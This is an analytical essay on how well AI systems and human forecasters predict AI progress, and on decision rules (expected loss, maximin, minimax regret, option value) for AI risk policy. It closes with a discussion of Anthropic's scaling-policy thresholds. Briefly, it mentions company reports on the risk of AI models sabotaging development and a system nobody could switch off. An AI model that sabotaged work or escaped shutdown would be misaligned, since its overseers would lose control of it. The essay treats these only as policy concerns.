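AI systems now make forecasts themselves. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares them with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Dataset questions, such as what a stock price or an economic statistic will be, come automatically from published data. Market questions come from prediction platforms and often concern one-off events. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the institute reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically level with superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

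The institute last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024 and had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions, which weakens the comparison. Metaculus compares humans and AI systems more directly by asking both the same questions. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a lead so small that luck alone would produce one at least as large 93.5 percent of the time. In spring 2025, the lead had been 20 points. Professionals still took the top four individual places in summer 2026, but they held six of the top ten, down from nine the season before.

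The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He reversed that view in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), partly because the models had begun to solve important open problems in mathematics. He works with a company that sells AI forecasts, but the scores from Metaculus and ForecastBench support his new view.

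Skilled forecasters improve accuracy most when there is plenty of evidence to find and weigh. Suppose the available evidence justifies a 90 percent probability that a model will pass a certain test by December, but only a 50 percent probability that AGI would double the rate of economic growth within five years. A skilled forecaster gives those probabilities, and a mediocre one gives 60 percent for both. On the test question, the skilled forecaster's expected Brier score (lower is better) is 0.09 and the mediocre forecaster's is 0.18. On the growth question, the scores are 0.25 and 0.26.

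Skill still protects against overconfidence. Someone who answered 95 percent to the second question would have an expected score of 0.45. An AI system that always recognised how little the evidence supported would therefore do better than a pundit, though mostly by giving a less definite answer.

AI forecasters may also make evidence less scarce, because they are cheap to run. They can answer thousands of questions about unlikely events, enough to find out whether a forecaster exaggerates small probabilities. Human forecasters would take years to answer that many. AI forecasters can also answer conditional questions, such as how a law would change the chance of some accident. Alexander says nobody yet knows whether AI makes these conditional forecasts well. Testing them is slow, because a forecast of what happens if a law passes can't be scored unless the law passes.

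AI systems base their forecasts on much the same public evidence as human experts do, and nobody can tell from that evidence how much capability it would take to transform an economy.

### Which way the errors ran

Forecasters were most accurate when predicting scores on existing benchmarks about a year ahead. In the AI Digest's survey, they came close on RE-Bench and were within 13 points on three of the other four benchmarks. They were much less accurate at predicting benchmark scores two or three years ahead, which they nearly always underestimated. Revenue forecasts were too low even one year ahead.

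Forecasters often overestimated change in the physical and social world. They expected too much from hydrogen, carbon capture and chip factories, and more public alarm and propaganda about AI than there was. They were right that AI wouldn't visibly change economic growth or employment, although someone who always predicted no change would have been right too.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has argued that AI becomes impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. Epoch AI's reviewer thought the survey's results largely supported this, apart from revenue, which grew faster than either group had expected. Revenue shows that customers find AI useful, but it doesn't measure how much AI adds to economic output.

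Many of the misses on capabilities probably share one cause, the faster progress that began in 2024, so they count for less than the same number of independent misses would. A forecaster who did not anticipate that change would have been too low on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and time horizons.

### One to three years, and then fifteen

Bayesians can find this record encouraging, because people gave probabilities to unprecedented events, such as an AI winning olympiad gold, and the outcomes showed which probabilities were poor. Todd says his forecasts improved after he corrected his two mistakes, and the superforecasters whom he ranks last have changed too. In spring 2026 their median date for an AI that completes eight-hour tasks with 80 percent success was 2028, two years earlier than the experts'. A Bayesian would also treat the direction of the errors as evidence and set her dates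 for AGI earlier than the panels' medians.

That adjustment could overshoot. People who answered the FrontierMath question after o3's announcement had just seen a large surprise, and they then expected too much progress. Bias in past forecasts is a good guide to the next error only if its cause is still present, so it is worth looking for the cause.

A post-Keynesian would point out that the questions resolved so far were short-term, precisely worded and mostly about quantities that somebody already measured. Keynes and Davidson accepted that forecasting could work under those conditions. The success of the no-change rule also fits Keynes's account of convention, in which people assume that the present will continue and are usually right until something important happens. Transformative AI would be such an event, and the no-change rule would score well every year until it arrived.

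Post-Keynesians can add that the largest errors came from a change in the pace of progress that hardly anyone had expected. A forecast of the 2040s would have to stay accurate through several such changes. It would also have to predict how AI capabilities translate into economic effects, where forecasters have so far been right mainly because they expected small effects.

The record supports the Bayesians on capabilities over a year or so. It gives them some support at three years, because even at that range experts had given a non-negligible probability to what happened. It gives very little support for the economic step. Two findings also weigh against using the record to choose whom to believe about the long run. Forecasters' short-run accuracy was not correlated with their views on extinction, and people with short and long timelines forecast the benchmarks about equally well.

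### What the questions due by 2030 could show

The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030, eight years after people answered them. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this 1 percent and experts 9 percent. If he has, that result alone will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91.

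Other questions concern the share of people in rich countries who work or look for work, and the share of American output that comes from software and information services. They will test forecasts of economic effects, which benchmarks don't measure. The Forecasting Research Institute also plans to check whether people who were accurate over three years were still accurate over eight. If they were, that would be the first direct evidence from this tournament that forecasting skill lasts beyond short horizons. If accuracy over three years did not predict accuracy over eight, a government could learn little from short-run records about whose forecasts for 2040 to trust.

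The panel's question about eight-hour tasks may be settled much sooner than either group forecast. If the horizon at 80 percent success was 3 hours in April 2026 and doubles every 3.6 to 7 months, it will pass 8 hours between September 2026 and February 2027. The superforecasters' date of 2028 would then be at least a year too late, and the experts' date about three years too late.

The width of forecasters' ranges matters more to the dispute between Bayesians and post-Keynesians than any median. Suppose people give 80 percent ranges for twenty unrelated questions, five to eight years ahead. If the ranges are well calibrated, about 16 should contain the answer, and the chance that 10 or fewer do is about 0.3 percent. A result near 16 would show that people can measure their own uncertainty over that period without stable frequencies. A result near 10, with misses that came from causes nobody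 had considered, would support Davidson. Forecasts on AI questions tend to be right or wrong together, so a real test would need many more than twenty questions, and the economic ones would matter most.

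## What each view implies for AI risk strategy

Governments will have to make many decisions about AI before the forecasting questions due by 2030 are resolved. Some people treat uncertainty about what AI will do as a reason in itself to go ahead or to stop. In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen and the blogger Scott Alexander argued about whether this reasoning is valid.

### Cowen's plunge and Alexander's fallacy

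In the Marginal Revolution post *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), Cowen wrote that most living Americans had never experienced radical technological change and that AI was about to bring it. He argued that nobody at the start of printing or of fossil fuels had much idea what would follow. He therefore recommended radical agnosticism, the view that every specific long-run scenario for AI is unlikely, including extinction. He suspected that people talk themselves into pessimism because it is easier to describe destruction than to describe how a transformed society would hold together.

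Cowen anticipated the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answered that America couldn't avoid the risk by holding back, because the calm would end whatever it did. If it held back, it would lose the benefits of AI, including help against other existential risks, and China might build the same systems first. He saw no prospect of an international agreement. So he wanted to "take the plunge", although he supported work on AI alignment and had funded some of it.

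Alexander replied on Astral Codex Ten that this was the "Safe Uncertainty Fallacy", the argument that a situation will be fine because nobody can predict anything about it. He considered three possible better versions of Cowen's argument. The first relies on a low base rate for extinction, but people can choose a different base rate that is high. The second counts scenarios, so that if extinction is one of a hundred possible futures, its chance is 1 percent. Alexander objected that listing more reasons for his alien starship's approach, such as studying humans, buying uranium or converting everyone to the crew's religion, would make the ship look safer without changing the danger. The third assigns zero probability to anything unproven. Doctors reasoned this way early in the covid pandemic, when they said there was no evidence that the virus spread between people, though nobody had yet studied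 the question.

Alexander's criticisms are sound, but he also proposed that someone totally uncertain about a statement should give it a 50 percent probability. This can't be right for every statement. Someone totally ignorant about AI would have to give 50 percent to extinction, 50 percent to survival under a permanent dictatorship and 50 percent to neither, which adds up to 150 percent.

Cowen could fairly reply that he compared two unpredictable paths and preferred the one with larger benefits, rather than inferring safety from uncertainty. But that comparison depends on his forecasts that the benefits will be large, that rivals would go ahead anyway and that no agreement is possible. A thorough agnostic would not make those forecasts. Even if a period of stability is ending, a government can still choose how fast to move and what precautions to take.

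Someone just as uncertain as Cowen could argue for stopping because nobody should gamble with humanity's survival. This argument also depends on other claims, mainly that stopping is safe and doesn't mean giving up too much. To get from uncertainty to a choice, people have to say what they would give up under each option and what it might prevent.

### One decision with invented numbers

Suppose a government has three options for a powerful new kind of AI and measures all losses in the same unit. The numbers are invented.

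- It can proceed without precautions. A catastrophe, if one happens, costs 100.
- It can monitor the technology and stop when a warning sign appears. Monitoring costs 1, and the trigger averts 80 percent of catastrophes.
- It can restrain development. This costs 5 in lost benefits and prevents the catastrophe entirely.

Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if the government proceeds without precautions. The expected losses are:

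- Proceed: 100*p*
- Monitor with a trigger: 1 + 20*p*
- Restrain: 5

Monitoring is better than proceeding when 1 + 20*p* is less than 100*p*, which means *p* is above 1.25 percent. Restraint is better than monitoring when 1 + 20*p* is more than 5, which means *p* is above 20 percent. The government therefore doesn't need to know whether *p* is 3 or 15 percent, because monitoring is best at both.

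Estimates in the public debate fall on both sides of these thresholds. With these costs, the superforecasters' median of 0.38 percent for extinction by 2100 would favour proceeding, the AI experts' median of 3 percent would favour monitoring, and the concerned group's initial median of 25 percent would favour restraint.

Other inputs matter as much as the probability. If the trigger averted only 40 percent of catastrophes, monitoring would be best only at probabilities between 2.5 and 6.7 percent, and if it averted less than 20 percent, monitoring would never be best. If the loss from a catastrophe were 10,000 instead of 100, restraint would be best at any probability above 0.2 percent, including the superforecasters' median.

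This last result is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor fear. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they warn that some people count every future life that extinction would prevent, which makes the loss so large that almost any probability justifies almost any precaution. Pascal argued similarly that even a tiny chance of God's existence justified belief. A Bayesian can correctly answer that the problem comes from the value placed on the loss, but a government that bases decisions on expected loss still has to choose that value, and the choice may matter more than the forecast.

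They also describe how Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15 percent. They would have wanted a figure about a thousand times lower before calling themselves that. In the invented example, a 15 percent probability favours monitoring, but if the loss from a catastrophe is set at 10,000, the same probability strongly favours restraint. Listeners can't tell what policy a speaker's 15 percent implies unless they know how bad she thinks a catastrophe would be.

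### Rules that leave the probability out

If nobody can justify a value for *p*, the government needs another way to choose. The economists Jeff Dominitz and Charles Manski describe the usual two-step approach in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). First, the decision-maker discards any option if another does at least as well in every possible situation and better in at least one. For example, a form of restraint that cost 8 and prevented no more than the one that costs 5 would be discarded. The decision-maker then chooses among the remaining options, but there is no single best rule for doing so.

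Two rules are especially common. Under the worst-case rule, also called maximin, the decision-maker chooses the option whose largest possible loss is smallest. Under minimax regret, she chooses the option whose largest regret is smallest, where regret is how much worse an option does than the best one available in the same situation.

| Option | Loss if there is no danger | Loss if there is danger | Worst loss | Largest regret |
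|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proceed | 0 | 100 | 100 | 95 |
| Monitor with a trigger | 1 | 21 | 21 | 16 |
| Restrain | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The figure of 21 is an average, since monitoring adds 1 and the trigger fails one time in five. Both rules favour restraint, and would do so even if the chance of danger were one in a million, because neither depends on that probability.

*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) explains that the worst-case rule and minimax regret, which people sometimes confuse, agree only in special cases. Suppose monitoring isn't available and restraint costs 90 instead of 5. A government following the worst-case rule would still restrain, because 90 is less than the 100 lost in a catastrophe. A government following minimax regret would proceed, because its regret would be 90 if restraint proved needless but only 10 if proceeding led to catastrophe.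 With just these two options, minimax regret favours restraint whenever it costs less than 50. Minimising expected loss gives the same threshold when *p* is 50 percent. A government that follows minimax regret here therefore acts as if it had accepted Alexander's figure for total uncertainty, even though the rule uses no probabilities.

The case for restraint also assumes that restraint is safe. Suppose instead that it might cause a catastrophe, with unknown probability, because a less careful country takes the lead or a pandemic arrives that AI could have stopped. Restraint could then lead to a loss of 105, compared with 100 from proceeding. If a triggered stop is too short to create this danger, monitoring has the lowest worst-case loss, 21, and the lowest maximum regret, 16, so both rules now favour it.

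The trigger's 80 percent success rate may itself be impossible to justify. If the government doesn't know whether the trigger will work, the worst losses are 100 for proceeding, 101 for monitoring and 105 for restraint, so the worst-case rule favours proceeding without any precautions. Minimax regret still favours monitoring, which has a maximum regret of 96, compared with 99 for proceeding and 105 for restraint.

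The worst-case rule has now favoured each of the three options in turn, only because someone thought of more ways for things to go wrong. People can imagine a catastrophe for almost any policy, so the rule is useful only if they first decide, at least roughly, which catastrophes are plausible enough to take seriously. Neither rule accounts for dangers nobody has listed, as Dominitz and Manski acknowledge in writing that the decision-maker must specify the possible situations in advance.

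Restraint could itself cause a catastrophe. If the chance of that is *q*, restraint's expected loss rises to 5 + 100*q*, and restraint beats monitoring only if *p* is greater than 20 percent plus five times *q*. If *q* is 2 percent, *p* has to be above 30 percent, and if *q* is 16 percent or more, restraint never beats monitoring. An advocate of a long halt therefore needs to estimate the dangers of the halt as well as those of AI.

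### When Sunstein would plan for the worst

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein defends a limited version of the worst-case rule in *‘We simply do not know’*, which uses AI as one example. He asks on what basis a Bayesian could put the chance of horrific harm from AI within 50 years at 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent. He thinks such pure uncertainty is rare in regulation, and that officials can usually put some limits on the probability or on the size of the benefits.

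Upper and lower bounds are often enough to make a decision. Sunstein calls this approach breakeven analysis. Suppose a cybersecurity rule would cost $100 million and bring benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. Regulators should adopt it even if they can't say which benefit in that range is most likely, because the smallest one exceeds the cost. Similarly, a government in the invented example would choose monitoring if it could narrow its estimate of *p* to between 2 and 15 percent.

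For harder cases, Sunstein borrows three conditions from the philosopher John Rawls. The worst-case rule makes sense if people can't assign probabilities, care little about what they give up by playing safe, and might face something unacceptable under the other options. Restraint at a cost of 5 fits these conditions well. Sunstein doubts that real AI policy does, since a government that eliminated every worst case of AI would also give up extraordinary gains in money, health and safety.

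One common objection is that only someone infinitely averse to risk would follow the worst-case rule, such as a person who refused a 99.9999 percent chance of great wealth because of a tiny chance of something terrible. Sunstein answers that this example assumes known probabilities, which are missing under Knightian uncertainty. He gives more weight to a practical problem. A society might face a thousand possible catastrophes of unknown probability, along with many lesser hazards that it knows are likely. If it spent heavily to remove even one of the catastrophes, it might have nothing left to address a serious harm with a 90 percent chance of occurring.

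So he asks how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much people lose by avoiding it. Officials can often answer both questions roughly without probabilities. If a new technology might bring $2 billion a year and at worst lose $10 million, he would allow it. When a catastrophe is possible and it would be imprudent to wait for more information, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, even if they later prove excessive.

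Earlier writers used the same reasoning about nuclear power and genetically modified crops, and Sunstein says those applications of it now look badly out of date. Rawls's second condition is the easiest to misjudge, because people can't easily see the benefits of a technology they have decided not to use.

### Keeping options open

In his 1937 article, Keynes treated holding money as one response to odds that nobody can calculate. Someone who keeps cash doesn't have to know which investment will do best, and can change plans cheaply. Post-Keynesians later made this desire for liquidity central to their account of uncertainty.

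They offer no formula for AI policy, but George Shackle's idea of a crucial decision suggests a rule of thumb, which is to avoid irreversible steps while the evidence is still improving. Suppose a company could publish a model's weights now for a benefit of 10, or study the model for a year first and publish later for a benefit of 8. If the model turns out to be dangerous, publishing it costs 60, and the study would reveal the danger in time. The numbers are again invented. With *p* as the chance that the model is dangerous, the expected benefits are:

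- Publish now: 10 − 60*p*
- Study first, then publish only if it is safe: 8 × (1 − *p*)

Studying first is better if *p* is above about 4 percent. If the company had to make a permanent decision now, it should withhold the model only if *p* were above 17 percent. The chance to learn lowers the threshold for caution because the company no longer has to give up all the benefits to be cautious.

Waiting is the worse choice if the year of study would reveal nothing, because the company then loses 2 and gains nothing. Cowen's point about China is also an argument about options. A country that loses its lead in AI by waiting may not be able to recover it, so waiting can itself be a crucial decision. Sunstein notes that American guidance on regulation suggested deferring decisions when data are lacking, but warned that delay can also do harm.

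If people's choices create the future, as post-Keynesians hold, there is no single probability of catastrophe to discover. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, makes a similar argument without relying on post-Keynesian economics. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejects the image of AI development as a roll of cosmic dice with a fixed chance of disaster. He argues that the risks depend on how developers build AI and how societies govern it, so people should ask how to build it as well as whether to. His company profits from building AI, which is a reason to examine this argument carefully, but a Bayesian can accept it by assigning a separate probability of catastrophe to each policy.

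### Policies that help even if the risk is small

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor propose resilience as their main alternative to forecasting catastrophe. Resilience means making society better able to absorb and recover from harm. They also make reducing uncertainty a major policy goal, and argue that drastic measures based on the difficulty of controlling superintelligent AI would make things much worse.

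Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) summarises resilience measures in four groups. The first protects democratic institutions and civil society, and the second builds the technical and policy skills needed for effective defences. The third helps however AI develops, and the fourth is based on the assumption that AI will remain under human control.

Measures that help however AI develops can make the dispute over probability irrelevant. Suppose that monitoring in the invented example also helped the government catch ordinary fraud, and that this saved as much as monitoring cost. The expected loss from monitoring would fall to 20*p*, which is never more than the 100*p* from proceeding. The government should then monitor even if it thinks catastrophe is practically impossible.

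The measures in the fourth group work only if people keep control of AI, so the case for them depends on how likely that is. Resilience also doesn't settle whether to go further. If *p* were 40 percent, the free monitoring would still leave an expected loss of 8, and restraint, with a loss of 5, would be better. Narayanan and Kapoor's rejection of restraint therefore relies on a judgement that the danger is smaller than this, or that restraint is more dangerous than its supporters think.

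Their case for reducing uncertainty is easier to support with a calculation. Suppose *p* is equally likely to be 1 percent or 30 percent. The average is 15.5 percent, so the government monitors, with an expected loss of 4.1. If it could learn from research which figure was correct, it would proceed at 1 percent, with an expected loss of 1, and restrain at 30 percent, with a loss of 5, for an average loss of 3. The research is therefore worth up to 1.1, which is more than the cost of monitoring. Research that could never change the government's choice would be worth nothing to it.

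### Forecasts as scenarios

The RAND review by Sarma and colleagues recommends planning for AI the way defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan. They choose plausible scenarios that would have serious consequences and be hard to handle without preparation, then work out responses without waiting for agreement on how likely the war is. On this approach, a forecast of AGI by 2030 is useful even if people dispute its probability, because it draws attention to preparations that nobody has made.

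Calling a scenario plausible is still a rough judgement about probability. It has to rule out scenarios like an alien invasion, but it doesn't have to distinguish a 5 percent chance from a 25 percent chance, so most people in the dispute can accept the approach.

The review looks for strategies that work reasonably well in many futures, which decision theorists call robust. Monitoring is robust in the invented example. If *p* could be anywhere from 0.1 to 30 percent, monitoring's expected loss is never more than 2 above the best option's. That gap could reach 25 for proceeding and 4.9 for restraint. A government that refused to choose a figure for *p* could still have a good reason to monitor.

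Sarma and colleagues also consider the argument that preparing too early does less harm than preparing too late. If transformative AI arrives in 2050 rather than the early 2030s, a government that prepared in the 2020s still has trained staff and better tests. But they warn that premature regulation can favour large companies over start-ups and discourage research, and that nobody can count the innovations people never pursue as a result. Taken far enough, the argument would justify almost any spending on precautions.

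They therefore recommend a different kind of evidence for each kind of policy:

- Security measures should respond when AI systems demonstrate a dangerous capability, before companies sell them.
- Support for research and computing infrastructure should continue whatever the forecasts say.
- Help for workers can respond to job losses and falling wages once they appear. But governments have to prepare the unemployment insurance and training programmes in advance, which takes years of legislation.

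The advice on research holds for different AI arrival dates but not for different views of the danger. Someone who thinks faster AI development greatly raises the risk of catastrophe wouldn't want a government to support it, regardless of timelines.

### What a trigger needs

Sarma and colleagues want governments to name developments that would make them reconsider their policies, such as AI completing software projects that last several weeks. But they are wary of automatic "trip wires". AI has already passed professional exams and mastered tests that their designers expected to stay difficult for years, without any dramatic change in policy. People find it hard to specify a threshold in advance, and then dispute its significance when AI crosses it. Still, an automatic trip wire makes it harder for a government or company to back out when acting becomes inconvenient.

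Setting any trigger also requires a forecast, because precautions take time. Suppose a government wants safeguards in place before AI can reliably complete a dangerous kind of project, and needs a year to build them. If the length of tasks that AI can complete doubles every 3.6 months, it will grow tenfold during that year. The government would have to start building the safeguards when AI could manage projects a tenth as long as the dangerous ones. If the doubling time were seven months, it could wait until AI could manage projects about a third as long.

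With a trigger, planners have to forecast the next year or so instead of 2040, and forecasters have done best over that shorter range. But a sudden jump in the rate of progress would use up the safety margin. Anthropic (2026) admitted in October 2024 that its techniques couldn't confidently predict the sixfold safety buffer in its earlier policy, and that it had relied on observation and rough predictions instead.

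### Anthropic's threshold in November 2026

Several AI companies publish frameworks that link precautions to capabilities. GovAI, which researches AI governance, says in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that these frameworks helped shape California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. The first version of Anthropic's framework, in 2023, committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability.

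The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) contains a threshold for AI that automates AI research. The company considers it met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if it observes or expects progress at double the baseline rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. "Double" means two years' progress in one, so if the baseline were a ninefold gain per year, the threshold would be a gain of about 81-fold.

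Deciding whether this has happened requires several contestable estimates, including how fast progress would have been without AI's help, which nobody can observe. METR's interval for the company's recent acceleration, 1.5 to 2.8 times, includes values above and below the threshold. The dispute over AI's share of that acceleration directly affects the second part of the test.

On 5 November 2026, METR wrote that it was plausible that Anthropic's July models had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In a report dated 9 November, Anthropic wrote that its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold but that this was uncertain. On 10 November the company told American regulators that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company's two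 statements can both be true, because the first is about a single model and the second is about the direction of the company's research.

Acting on an expectation gives the company time to prepare, which it would lose if it waited for a model that had clearly crossed the line, but outsiders can't easily check an expectation. In February 2026 Anthropic had already said that ruling out that a model had crossed an earlier version of this threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It responded by publishing reports on the risk of sabotage for its most capable models without first settling whether they had crossed it. This was a sensible precaution, because a report takes little effort compared with the value of what it might reveal.

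Once the threshold is crossed, Anthropic's policy calls for stronger security, closer monitoring of its own AI development, and outside review of its risk reports, but it doesn't require the company to stop. Anthropic commits to delaying development if necessary when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, which is another forecast. It also aims to follow its industry-wide safety recommendations when it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, less careful developers would set the pace. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that in February 2026 the company had broken promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. Both points have some force, and they suggest that a trigger is more reliable when an outside body can enforce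 it on every competitor.

Governments can avoid some of these disputes by using quantities that are easy to measure. As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. A company can know this before training starts. But if better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every eight months, a company could match the same ability with an eighth of the compute two years later and stay below the threshold. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and they would need a forecast of algorithmic progress to know by how much.

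### Which decisions need a probability

Some decisions don't require a probability of catastrophe, or even a range, because one option is best however likely catastrophe is. A company should fix security flaws that criminals already exploit, whatever it thinks about superintelligence. Governments don't need to agree on a date for AGI to pay for independent tests of AI systems or to require companies to report how much of their research AI does. Both measures cost little and would inform almost every later decision.

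A range is enough when the same option is best, or nearly best, across all of it. This is true of most monitoring, emergency planning and programmes like the minister's retraining scheme, which is worth funding if the whole range lies above 10 percent. In these cases, Bayesians and people who prefer Belief and Plausibility can usually agree on the policy even if they disagree about the numbers. A range is also enough for deciding when to act on a trigger, if forecasts of the next year or two are reasonably accurate.

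Governments need something closer to a probability when a measure is expensive, hard to reverse, and justified by some estimates in the range but not by others. The clearest cases are a halt to AI development lasting many years and a decision to deploy a system that nobody could later switch off. Judging either one requires estimating the danger with and without it, and the estimates in the public debate differ by a factor of a hundred or more. Officials who divide a fixed budget among AI, pandemics and nuclear war also need at least rough probabilities.

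Expected-loss calculations can't supply the missing evidence for these decisions, and worst-case rules favour whichever option has the fewest imagined disasters. A government can sometimes replace one large decision with several smaller ones, for example by agreeing to a six-month pause with a review at the end instead of an indefinite halt. If it can't, the minister has to judge both risks and should publish her judgement so that voters and the affected companies can challenge it.
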